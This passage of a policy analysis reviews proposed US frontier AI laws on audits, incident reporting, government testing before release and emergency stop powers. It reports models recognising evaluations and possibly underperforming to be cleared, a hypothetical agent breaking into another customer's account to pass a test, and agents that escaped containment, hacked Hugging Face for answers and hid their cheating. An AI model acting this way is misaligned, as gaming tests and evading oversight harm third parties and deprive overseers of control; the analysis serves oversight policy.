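A compliance audit can't show that a plan is bad. If Midco's framework allowed it to release a model that could help design a pathogen, Midco would pass the audit as long as it followed the framework. For very large developers, the FRONTIER Act also requires an assessment of the plan itself. Bigco must hire an independent verification organization, a private body licensed by the Under Secretary, to assess whether its plan, management, monitoring and safeguards keep catastrophic risk acceptably low.

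This organization would work with Bigco continuously and report to Bigco and the Under Secretary at the same time, at least every six months. Bigco then has 14 days to describe what it will do about any recommended corrections, and the organization has another seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that response is enough. If new information overturns an earlier finding, the organization must file a supplemental report within seven days. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, who can then consider an emergency order.

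All of these judgments depend on whether safeguards are acceptable, meaning adequate to ensure that a model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. Putting numbers into this test can give strange results, even though it sounds sensible.

Suppose a model brings benefits worth $20 billion a year and has a 1 in 100 chance each year of causing an incident that kills 100,000 people. The expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year. At $13 million per death, close to the value the Department of Transportation uses in its cost-benefit analyses, the expected loss is $13 billion a year. The benefits are larger, so the model passes a cost-benefit test.

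Suppose a safeguard costing $100 million a year would halve the risk. It would prevent 500 expected deaths a year, a benefit worth $6.5 billion, so almost anyone would say Bigco should buy it. Negligence law would require it, but the bill's definition does not, because the model already passes without it. The definition compares total benefits with total risk, so it lets developers of more useful models leave more danger in place.

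The result also depends on a probability that nobody knows. If the chance were 1 in 50 instead of 1 in 100, the expected loss would be $26 billion and the same model would fail. Assessors cannot reliably tell those probabilities apart for a kind of disaster that has never happened.

The standard has a reasonable purpose, since a law that allowed no catastrophic risk would probably ban every frontier model, including ones that find security flaws in hospital software before criminals do. The Food and Drug Administration also weighs benefits against risks when it approves a drug, but drug trials measure both, and the patients who take the risk also get the benefits. With a frontier model, customers and shareholders get most of the benefits while people who never use it share the risk. Congress could improve the standard by also requiring any safeguard whose cost is small compared with the risk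 it removes, and by counting only the benefits that safer models already on the market do not provide.

If a verification organization found Bigco's safeguards inadequate, the bill would put little direct pressure on Bigco to fix them. It penalizes Bigco for failing to hire a verification organization, give it access, respond to it or publish its report, but has no express penalty for declining to make the recommended corrections. The Under Secretary's licensing rules must specify when corrective action is mandatory, which might close this gap. Otherwise, the pressure would come from publicity and from lawsuits, where victims could show a jury that Bigco ignored a written warning.

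### Who would do the auditing

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no independent private market for assessments exists yet, so the government should do the checking first and hand it over gradually if good firms emerge. The FRONTIER Act relies on private firms from the start. Bigco's duty to hire one begins a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first organization with capacity to take on the work. If the Under Secretary used the full 180 days to write licensing rules, the duty would begin at least 18 months after enactment. If no organization ever got a license, it would never begin.

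The Under Secretary's office might also struggle to do its work. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* reports that the bill sets up the office only by defining its title. An earlier discussion draft from June, the Great American AI Act, would have authorized $100 million a year for three years and special hiring powers to pay technical experts more. Without a budget or staff, the office would have to write three sets of rules in six months and then judge every license applicant's technical plans.

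Assessors also lack agreed methods for evaluating frontier models, as Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, which makes it hard to say what a passing result means. Models can also sometimes tell when they are being tested, and a model that recognizes a test might behave better during the audit than afterward. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins, Pimpale and colleagues (2025) gave models a mix of transcripts from tests and transcripts of real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where guessing earns 0.5 and perfect sorting earns 1, while human judges scored 0.92. Models have become much more capable since then.

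AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) quotes Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which favors mandatory audits for all frontier developers, as saying of newer models, "It's getting harder to understand why they're doing what they're doing." That difficulty is a reason for more auditing, but it also limits what audits can show. Some researchers want to grade audits by assurance level, so that readers could distinguish a short review of one product from a deep investigation of a whole company, including its security and the models it uses internally. The FRONTIER Act gives verification organizations the access they need for a deep investigation, but leaves the methods to the Under Secretary's rules and each organization's own plan.

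Other industries have had the same trouble with auditors whose clients choose and pay them. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, ran a two-year experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, each factory hired its own auditor. These auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the particulate limit, but independent measurements found that 59 percent did.

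One experiment changed how pollution audits worked for a random group of plants, assigning the auditors at random, paying them from a central fund and rechecking some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants cut their pollution. Measuring smoke is much easier than judging an AI safety plan, so an AI auditor who wanted to please a client would probably be even harder to catch.

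Financial auditing still has serious problems after a large reform that did not change who pays auditors. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the next year in an accounting scandal. In 2002 Congress barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to companies they audit and created a board to inspect their work, but companies still choose and pay their auditors. In 2023 the board's staff estimated that 46 percent of the audits they reviewed had serious gaps in evidence. The board picks many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower.

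Auditors can also miss what a company hides. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland visited the French breast implant maker PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice. PIP hid from the inspectors that it was filling implants with cheap industrial silicone. French authorities uncovered the fraud in 2010.

The FRONTIER Act applies some of these lessons. The Under Secretary could order extra assessments to check earlier findings, much like the rechecks in Gujarat. An organization would lose its license if a model it had verified turned out to have unacceptable risk, unless it had flagged the problem and the developer had failed to fix it, which gives the organization a strong reason to report problems. The Government Accountability Office would report every year on whether these organizations were independent of the industry.

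But Bigco would still choose and pay its assessor. Few companies would be in the top tier, so losing one client could ruin a small verification firm. The bill also protects licensed assessors from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by willful misconduct. This may be necessary to get anyone to take on the work, but it leaves the loss of a license as the main penalty for a careless assessor. Assigning assessors at random and paying them from a common fund would be a simple improvement. The bill already collects fees from large developers to pay for registration, so Congress could add a fee for assessments.

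### What companies must report

The FRONTIER Act also requires every frontier developer, even Smallco, to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. It lists four kinds:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or copies them out;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens during a test designed to bring out such behavior.

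*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, points out that three of the four kinds of incident do not require any harm. This is useful because stolen weights can be dangerous long before anyone uses them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell law enforcement within 24 hours.

The Hugging Face attack would probably count as a loss of control even though it began inside a test, because the exception for tests applies only to deception. The AI Kill Switch Act is narrower, covering only incidents outside structured testing and only systems that a company offers to others, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The attack came just before the bill, but it might not have triggered the bill's reporting duty because the model was unreleased.

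The FRONTIER Act does not define "loss of control," however. A broad reading would require a report within 72 hours for each of the more than 80 losses of control that OpenAI disclosed to California, while a narrow reading might cover only the Hugging Face attack. Regulators can take years to settle this kind of question. Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks, but Khan notes that the law still lacked a settled definition of a reportable incident in June 2026.

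The 72-hour reporting deadline is shorter than the 15 days in California's law and in the June draft. New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, also uses 72 hours and takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to METR's *Frontier AI regulations*. The bill lets developers amend their reports because early ones will contain mistakes.

The reporting period begins only when a company knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened. This favors companies with poor monitoring, which may never learn of incidents that a developer logging everything its agents do would find and have to report. A separate proposal, described in *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act* from Nathaniel Moran's office, would also require developers to report dangerous capabilities. This would give the government some warning before a failure, but it would have the same weakness, since a company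 can only report capabilities it has tested for.

### Employees who report problems

Some PIP staff knew what the inspectors were missing. Employees are often the only people who can tell the government that a company has misled its auditor, and they may lose their jobs for it. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Lori Trahan's office, lists rules against retaliation among the June draft's main requirements. The FRONTIER Act has no such rules, and ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticizes it for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations.

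The bill would create a confidential channel through which any member of the public, including an employee, could report a critical safety incident. The channel covers only incidents, so someone who knew that their company had lied to an auditor might not be able to use it. The Under Secretary must review reports from developers but only "may" review reports from the public. The channel's provisions do not protect employees whose employer finds out that they made a report.

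*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Washington research center CSIS, found that most of them protect whistleblowers. California's law does, but New York's does not.

Obernolte has sponsored a separate House bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. It would let AI workers who suffered retaliation complain to the Labor Department and, if the department took too long, go to federal court. A worker who won could get the job back and double the lost pay. In April 2026 Obernolte and Ted Lieu also included support for AI whistleblowers in a larger package, the American Leadership in AI Act. Since a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act already supports whistleblower protections, adding them back to that bill should be one of the easier changes.

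### The November proposals

On November 19, Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act, according to Targeted News Service, but she had not published the full text a week later. Lau and colleagues say she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not signed on to the changes. One of the changes would let states keep stricter laws.

The revision deals with several of the weaknesses above. Developers would have to report near misses as well as incidents, and they would be responsible for incidents they should have known about, which would remove much of the advantage of not looking for them. The government could also order a company to fix a problem, such as inadequate safeguards, rather than rely on the company to act voluntarily.

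Pilots have reported near misses confidentially to NASA since 1976, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally does not penalize an unintentional violation that a pilot reports within ten days. AI companies would have less reason to be frank if state attorneys general could use their reports in lawsuits. Congress could shield near-miss reports from such use while leaving companies fully liable for actual harm.

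According to Lau and colleagues, developers would also have to disclose their use of AI to build its own successors (recursive self-improvement) and have that work audited. The July bill covers this work only indirectly. Midco would send the government a summary of the risks from its internal models, normally every three months, and Bigco's verification organization would also examine internal use. But a company would not need to publish a transparency report for a model it never released, even if it were using that model to design its next one. Six months between assessments could also be too long if models improved quickly with little human involvement.

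The same day, Democrats Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes safety frameworks, incident reporting, outside checks and civil penalties, and leaves room for stricter state rules. These parts are much the same as in Trahan's revision. The main difference may be political, because the outline has a Republican sponsor and Trahan's revision does not yet have one.

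The sponsors are still asking experts and committees for advice on the text, and have not settled who would choose and pay the outside auditors or what standard a model would have to meet. Lieu, whom House Democrats have elected to their fourth-ranking post, is drafting his own bill on testing, auditing and disclosure.

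## Government testing before a model is released

Private auditors can check whether a company follows its safety plan, but they may lack the classified information needed for some tests of a model. Testers need some of that information to judge whether a chatbot's advice on making a nerve agent would work, or whether its attack on a power grid would succeed. Congress could therefore have federal agencies test the most capable models before companies release them.

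In a pre-release test, a developer gives a government team access to a model, and the team measures how much the model would help an attacker. The current voluntary program and the bills in Congress differ most on the next step, deciding what to do about the result.

### What the testers measure

CAISI leads the government's unclassified testing. The administration had renamed the office by November 2026, and NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* says it focuses on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons risks. Anthropic and OpenAI signed testing agreements with CAISI in August 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on May 5, 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports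 that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

Developers often give government testers a version of the model with its safeguards weakened or removed. If the ordinary version refuses to write an attack program, testers learn that the refusal works but not whether the model could write the program. They need to know both, because someone who stole the weights could train the refusals away.

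In a typical hacking test, the model gets a copy of some software in a sealed environment and has to find a flaw, then write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to break in. The government has published little about its own versions of these tests. *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that CAISI compared the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro with others using nine public benchmarks and one internal test, while the interagency taskforce working with CAISI has not disclosed which benchmarks it will use.

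Chemical and biological tests are meant to measure uplift, which is how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. CAISI and the company Scale AI built a test of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or bad purposes. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that about 30 models answered half of the questions correctly on average, and the best answered about 67 percent correctly. Even when models recognized that a question could be dangerous, they usually answered it. Making a weapon also takes materials and laboratory skill, so scores like these are a better guide to whether the risk is growing than to how large it is.

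### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it would give its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected partners, though no law required this restriction. The model was unusually good at hacking, and the company wanted the partners to strengthen their defenses before the technology spread, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

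In May, Anthropic gave members of the House Homeland Security Committee a live demonstration of its Mythos model finding software flaws, according to ExecutiveGov. Mythos and a similar OpenAI model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, could also exploit serious flaws on their own and at scale, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* (2026). The ability to exploit flaws is more worrying because it mainly helps attackers, while finding flaws also helps the people who repair software.

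Mondaq reports that the two models changed the administration's view of whether the government should be involved before a release. A May draft of an executive order would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that some in the industry wanted 14 days. President Trump canceled a first signing because he did not want to slow innovation, then signed a 30-day version on June 2.

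### What the June order does

The order, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to set up a voluntary program. It works in three steps:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA), which both protects government networks and spies on foreign ones, leads classified tests of a model's hacking ability. Its director decides whether the model is a "covered frontier model."
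2. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can prepare.

The order defines a covered model by what it can do, so it avoids the main weakness of a compute threshold, which could miss a small model that hacks well. But the definition concerns only hacking, so a model that was good at designing pathogens and poor at hacking would fall outside the order. CAISI could still test that model under its own agreements.

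The order sets no consequence for a bad test result, so a developer could learn that its model was dangerous and still release it. The order also rules out using the program to create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement."

The administration finished the program's rules by early August and kept them secret. Companies do not have to publish results or say whether they took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. OpenAI chose to disclose in September that it had submitted its Astra model, and Altman called the process "productive."

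### How voluntary the program is

Events in June made the program look less voluntary than its text suggests. On June 9, before the program existed, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model in the same class as Mythos, with added safeguards for general use. Three days later the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict both models, and Anthropic withdrew them from all customers. The department first let named organizations use Mythos again, noting in its letter that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on release protocols, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The shutdown lasted 19 days.

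At the government's request, OpenAI limited its June 26 release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. The administration cleared a broad release on July 8. On the left, the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the testing program voluntary "in name only," and on the right, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes it as involuntary preapproval.

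They have a good case, since a company that has just watched a competitor lose its best product for 19 days will hesitate to refuse a request. The June order may have created a licensing system without the parts that usually protect applicants, such as a published standard, a deadline and a right to appeal. Congress's choice may be whether to give that system rules.

### What 30 days would have caught

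A 30-day test would almost certainly have caught Mythos's alarming ability to write exploits, because hacking benchmarks measure that kind of skill. Anthropic had already found it, so the test would have mattered more with a developer that had not looked for the ability or had not disclosed it.

Testing before release might also have spared Anthropic's customers the June shutdown. The government lifted its controls after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*. This suggests that officials had found the first set too weak. A review before June 9 could have found the same problem before anyone depended on the model.

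Testing safeguards takes time because failures can be rare. If one in every 10,000 attempts to trick a model into helping with an attack succeeds, a team making 1,000 attempts a day has about a 10 percent chance of seeing at least one success on the first day, 75 percent within 14 days and 95 percent within 30 days. After release, 10 million attempts by the public would produce about 1,000 successes. Real attackers also learn from each other's failures, so they would probably succeed more often.

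A 30-day government test would probably not have shown how much Mythos would help a real attacker, since benchmarks use prepared targets and real attacks depend on time, money and skill. Thirty days would also have been too short to repair much software. Anthropic's partners had about two months with Mythos before Fable came out, and that early access probably did more for defense than the government test would have.

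A review that begins when a company prepares to release a model comes too late to prevent incidents during earlier internal testing. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* describes a letter from ten House members saying that OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test and that OpenAI did not notice for about a week.

### Two bills that would require testing

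Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938, on September 29, 2025. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on November 10, 2026. Both would make testing mandatory, but they treat a bad result very differently:

| | Must developers take part? | Who tests | What follows a bad result |
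|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 order | No | NSA and other agencies | Nothing, under the order's text |
| CAISI agreements | No | CAISI and partner agencies | Advice to the developer |
| Risk Evaluation Act | Yes, above 10^26 operations | Energy Department | A report to the developer and evidence for Congress |
| American AI Security Act | Yes, for covered models | NSA | The developer generally has to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release |

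The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing program. Developers would have to hand over whatever the program needed, including code, training data and weights. This duty would begin when a company took steps to start a training run, so the department could test a model long before release. Nobody could release a covered model without taking part, and violations would cost at least $1 million a day, with no maximum.

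Under the bill, a developer that took part fully in the testing program could release a model even if it did very badly on every test, because the program's purpose is to gather evidence for Congress. Within 360 days, the Energy Department would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight. It would also have to develop options, including possible nationalization, in case AI seemed likely to surpass human abilities in most fields. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

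The bill tells the department to measure some things that would be hard to test. It defines a "loss-of-control scenario" to include a system that behaves contrary to its instructions, which would cover a chatbot that writes three paragraphs when a user asks for one. The department would also have to estimate the likelihood of "a significant erosion" of civil liberties, competition and healthy labor markets, which no laboratory test of a single model could do.

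Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a commentary, notes that the bill provides no new money and argues that the duty to supply information, backed by fines, already amounts to regulation. As of June 2026, the bill had not moved since its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*.

The American AI Security Act comes closer to requiring a license. The Commerce Department would write the rules. Before a covered model's first release, and again after substantial modifications, the NSA would examine whether it could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The review would last 30 days, with one possible 30-day extension. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, according to MeriTalk.

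This default protects companies from a slow agency, but it makes the law's effectiveness depend on the NSA's staffing. Suppose five developers each submit four models or major updates a year. The NSA would have an average of 1.6 models under review at any time with 30-day reviews and 3.3 with 60-day reviews, which seems manageable. If the Commerce Department defined "substantial modification" so broadly that each developer submitted 40 updates a year, the average would be ten times higher, and many models would probably pass because the NSA didn't finish reviewing them in time.

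The start of the review period also matters. Companies planning a large merger must notify the antitrust agencies and usually wait 30 days, but if the agencies ask for more information, the wait continues until 30 days after the companies supply it. Without a similar rule, a developer could use up the review period by answering the NSA's questions slowly.

Gottheimer is the senior Democrat on the House intelligence subcommittee that oversees the NSA, so he will be well placed to reintroduce the bill in January.

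### Delay and the Constitution

A developer loses some sales and part of its lead over competitors during a 30-day wait, though much of the review could overlap with its own final checks. Extensions would have to be rare, because a company that releases a major update every three months would spend two-thirds of the year under review if every review were fully extended.

Delay would affect American developers more than foreign ones, because an American law could do little to make a foreign company wait. CAISI assesses Chinese models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, but usually after their developers have published the weights. But early testing is most valuable for models with public weights, because nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied, whereas a company that controls its model can repair a weak safeguard later.

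A law requiring approval before release could also face a First Amendment challenge. Developers might argue that publishing a model is speech, a question courts have not settled. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a film censorship law and held that any such system must decide quickly, require the censor to go to court, and provide a prompt court ruling. A short deadline like the one in Gottheimer's bill would help a licensing law survive a challenge, and Congress could also provide for fast court review.

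### Who can do the testing

CAISI would struggle to take on a mandatory program. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. If each specialist cost $250,000 a year in salary and overhead, the whole budget would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing time. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His successor resigned a few months later, and the center has had no permanent director since. It has also stopped publishing its safety reports, and two former officials said the administration had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office.

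The NSA has far more money and many employees with security clearances. Gottheimer argues that outside testing organizations lack the clearances and capacity to replace a government review. But under the June order the NSA both writes the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes using federally funded research centers such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory as independent assessors. These centers already have secure facilities and defense contracts, and they do not depend on AI companies for money. This seems like a sensible compromise, though it would lengthen a review that companies already think is too long.

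The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it breaks into foreign networks and can gain from learning about the security flaws a new model finds before anyone fixes them. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argues that nobody can yet certify a model as safe, and that the real value of early access is the head start it gives the government, including in offensive hacking. If that is right, the secrecy makes sense for the NSA but gives the public little reason to trust a passing result.

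Some secrecy is unavoidable, because a published hacking benchmark would help attackers and would soon end up in training data, where models could learn the answers. The rule for which models need review can still be public. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) points to export rules for encryption, under which the government published the key lengths that triggered controls but kept its assessment methods classified. An AI law could list the abilities that trigger a review, such as breaking into a well-defended network without human help, and keep the test secret.

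### Models that recognize a test

Needham and colleagues found that models can often tell a test from real use. This creates a different problem for tests of dangerous abilities than for safety audits, because a model might do badly on purpose and be wrongly cleared. The Risk Evaluation Act's definition of scheming includes a system hiding "its true capabilities and objectives", and the bill calls for blind evaluations where feasible. It does not define these evaluations, but they would presumably disguise a test as ordinary use.

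Testers could learn more with access to a model's weights, because they could train the model on sample hacking tasks, which makes hidden skills easier to detect. The Risk Evaluation Act would let the Energy Department demand weights, but each additional copy would give foreign intelligence services another opportunity to steal them.

AI agents are also difficult to test, because many tests check only the final result. The AI researcher Sayash Kapoor told the Associated Press that a test of an agent booking a flight might check only whether the booking was correct. An agent that logged into another customer's account to make the booking would pass. To catch this, reviewers have to read the whole record of what the agent did, which takes much longer and makes a 30-day limit harder to meet.

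### Preparing the defenders

After a test finds that a model has a dangerous hacking ability, someone still has to repair the software it could attack. So the June order also gives work to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security that helps protect civilian networks. CISA must set binding rules for civilian agencies and make defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate, available to operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Later in June, CISA ordered agencies to prioritize repairs by risk, because AI is shortening the time between a repair's release and the first attacks on systems that lack it.

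In November, House Republicans introduced four bills to strengthen this work, ExecutiveGov reports. Under the AI INSIGHT Act, from Matt Van Epps of Tennessee, CISA would help federal civilian agencies track the AI agents on their networks, keep the agents' access to a minimum, monitor their activity and turn them off if necessary. The SECURE IT Act, from Andy Ogles, also of Tennessee, would write into law the department's existing responsibility for the information technology sector.

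The ROOT CAUSE Act, from Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, would create a board inside CISA to investigate major cyber incidents, including those involving AI. The board could not regulate anyone, and nobody would face liability because of its findings. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes in much the same way, and companies tend to be more open with an investigator who cannot punish them. But unlike the safety board, which is independent of the agency that regulates airlines, the new board might have to investigate mistakes made by the agency it belongs to.

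The BRIDGE AI Act, from Vince Fong of California, would start a pilot program to bring AI specialists into CISA from national laboratories, universities and companies. A Senate spending proposal for fiscal 2027 would give CISA about $2.68 billion, $77 million more than in 2026, including more than $60 million to hire staff for critical positions. CAISI, the NSA and the Energy Department would often need the same specialists to test models, and AI companies pay them much more than the government can.

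## Emergency orders, pauses and bans

Testing a model for dangerous abilities protects people only if someone can then stop the model. No federal AI statute gives officials that power, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to effectively take two of Anthropic's models off the market. Members of Congress and AI companies have since proposed powers designed for this purpose. Some proposals would allow emergency orders to halt or restrict one company's model because of a particular danger, while others would set standing limits on every developer.

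### What the June order left unsettled

The department's letter of June 12 required government approval before foreign nationals could use Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes this as an unprecedented use of export control law. The letter did not order a shutdown, but Anthropic shut both models down for everyone because it could not limit access by nationality, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). Anthropic cooperated instead of going to court.

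Accounts of why the department issued the order differ. David Sacks, the administration's former AI czar, said officials did so "reluctantly" after Anthropic refused to fix or withdraw the model, according to the Miami Herald (2026). The legal forum Just Security found it unclear why the department had singled out Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labeled a supply chain risk in February. Anthropic sued over the label, and a federal judge blocked it as probably unlawful, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker. Outsiders could not easily tell whether the June order was a response to a real danger or a continuation of that dispute.

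The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected to the lack of a reasoned and transparent process. The legal research group LawAI called a federal framework "an urgent necessity" whether or not the order was wise. The government had shown that it could stop a model, but according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), it still had no clear answer on who should make that decision, what evidence it should be based on, or how the public would know it was justified.

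### Three ways to write a stop power

Three proposals would settle those points differently. The FRONTIER Act would give the power to the Secretary of Commerce. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, would give it to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of CISA. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would leave the decision to a judge, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

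| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A "present or impending" catastrophic risk | An incident that has already happened, such as a loss of control, or unintended conduct that kills 10 people or does $100 million in damage | A foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Who decides | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
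| Time limit | 45 days for a provisional order, 90 for a final one, renewable | None | None reported |
| Review | Hearing inside the department; a court can review only final orders | Reconsideration within five days, then a federal appeals court | The judge rules before the model stops |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million a day, and up to 10 years in prison for willful violations | $20 million a day | Contempt of court |

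The SAFE AI Act, which Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer outlined in November, would also include emergency authority. Its sponsors have not yet introduced a text that would set the trigger and time limit.

The FRONTIER Act's trigger may cover harms that are years away. The version before the U.S. House of Representatives defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk," and a catastrophic risk is itself only a chance of harm. A model that might help someone build a pathogen three years from now therefore arguably presents that risk today. A judge might apply the ordinary meaning of "imminent," but Congress could avoid the dispute by requiring that the harm itself be possible within a stated period.

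Suppose the Secretary served a provisional order on Bigco, the invented company in the top tier, on March 1. Unless the danger was too urgent, Bigco would already have had notice and a chance to fix the problem. It would have until March 11 to request a hearing. The Secretary would have to hold the hearing and decide within 30 days, and would bear the burden of showing adequate evidence. The provisional order would lapse by April 15 at the latest. To keep the model stopped, the Secretary would need a final order with written findings, and could renew it every 90 days only by making new findings. Each order would have to state the conditions for ending it, and the Secretary would have to lift it once Bigco met them.

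The bill's weak point is the first 45 days. No court could review a provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one, except to hear a claim that the power itself is unconstitutional. If the provisional order lapsed, a judge would never consider whether the Secretary had good reasons. The June shutdown of Anthropic's models lasted 19 days, so the department could have done the same under this bill without defending its reasons in court. Congress would get a copy of the order within three days, but the Secretary would have to publish only final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order. Letting a company ask a judge for a quick ruling after ten days or so would fix much of this.

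The bill would also make its emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That would prevent some repeats of what happened in June. But an administration that gave another reason, such as keeping a model from foreign spies, could probably still use export controls.

The AI Kill Switch Act has a narrower trigger in one way, because an incident must already have happened, but the Secretary then has more freedom. The order must be proportionate to the incident and could range from suspending one user's account to shutting down the whole system. It has no expiry date. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and if the Secretary doesn't reply within five days, the request is denied. The bill also requires companies to build the switch in advance. The department must consider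 whether using it would disrupt critical infrastructure, along with measures such as moving customers to an earlier version of the model, which a hospital that relies on the model would need.

Anthropic's draft would protect developers the most, because the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington before suspending a model, and no other agency could suspend one at all. The company's fight with the Pentagon gives it a reason to trust judges more than Cabinet secretaries. Requiring a judge's approval need not be slow, since federal courts can issue temporary restraining orders within hours. The larger obstacle is what the department would have to prove. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (Baker Botts, 2026) notes that no incident the leading labs have disclosed has caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety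 bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that critics said the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Anthropic promised to rewrite the draft's provisions on state law.

### The Hugging Face breach

The July 2026 attack is the best available test of these triggers. More than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and broke into Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). They tried to hide their cheating and told one another they were breaking their supervisors' instructions. The model behind the agents had not been released.

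The AI Kill Switch Act's list of incidents includes almost exactly this conduct. A system hiding its actions from monitoring, or pursuing a goal its developer did not intend, would count even if nobody was hurt. But the bill excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing." OpenAI could say that the whole episode was a test. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. The bill does not define "other structured testing," so either side might win.

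A second obstacle is that the bill covers only companies that offer a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. OpenAI meets that test for ChatGPT. It may not meet the test for a model that no customer had used, depending on whether "such technology" in the bill means that particular model or the company's large models in general. The bill's drafting date is July 13, about a week before OpenAI took responsibility for the break-in, which may explain why the bill fits the case poorly.

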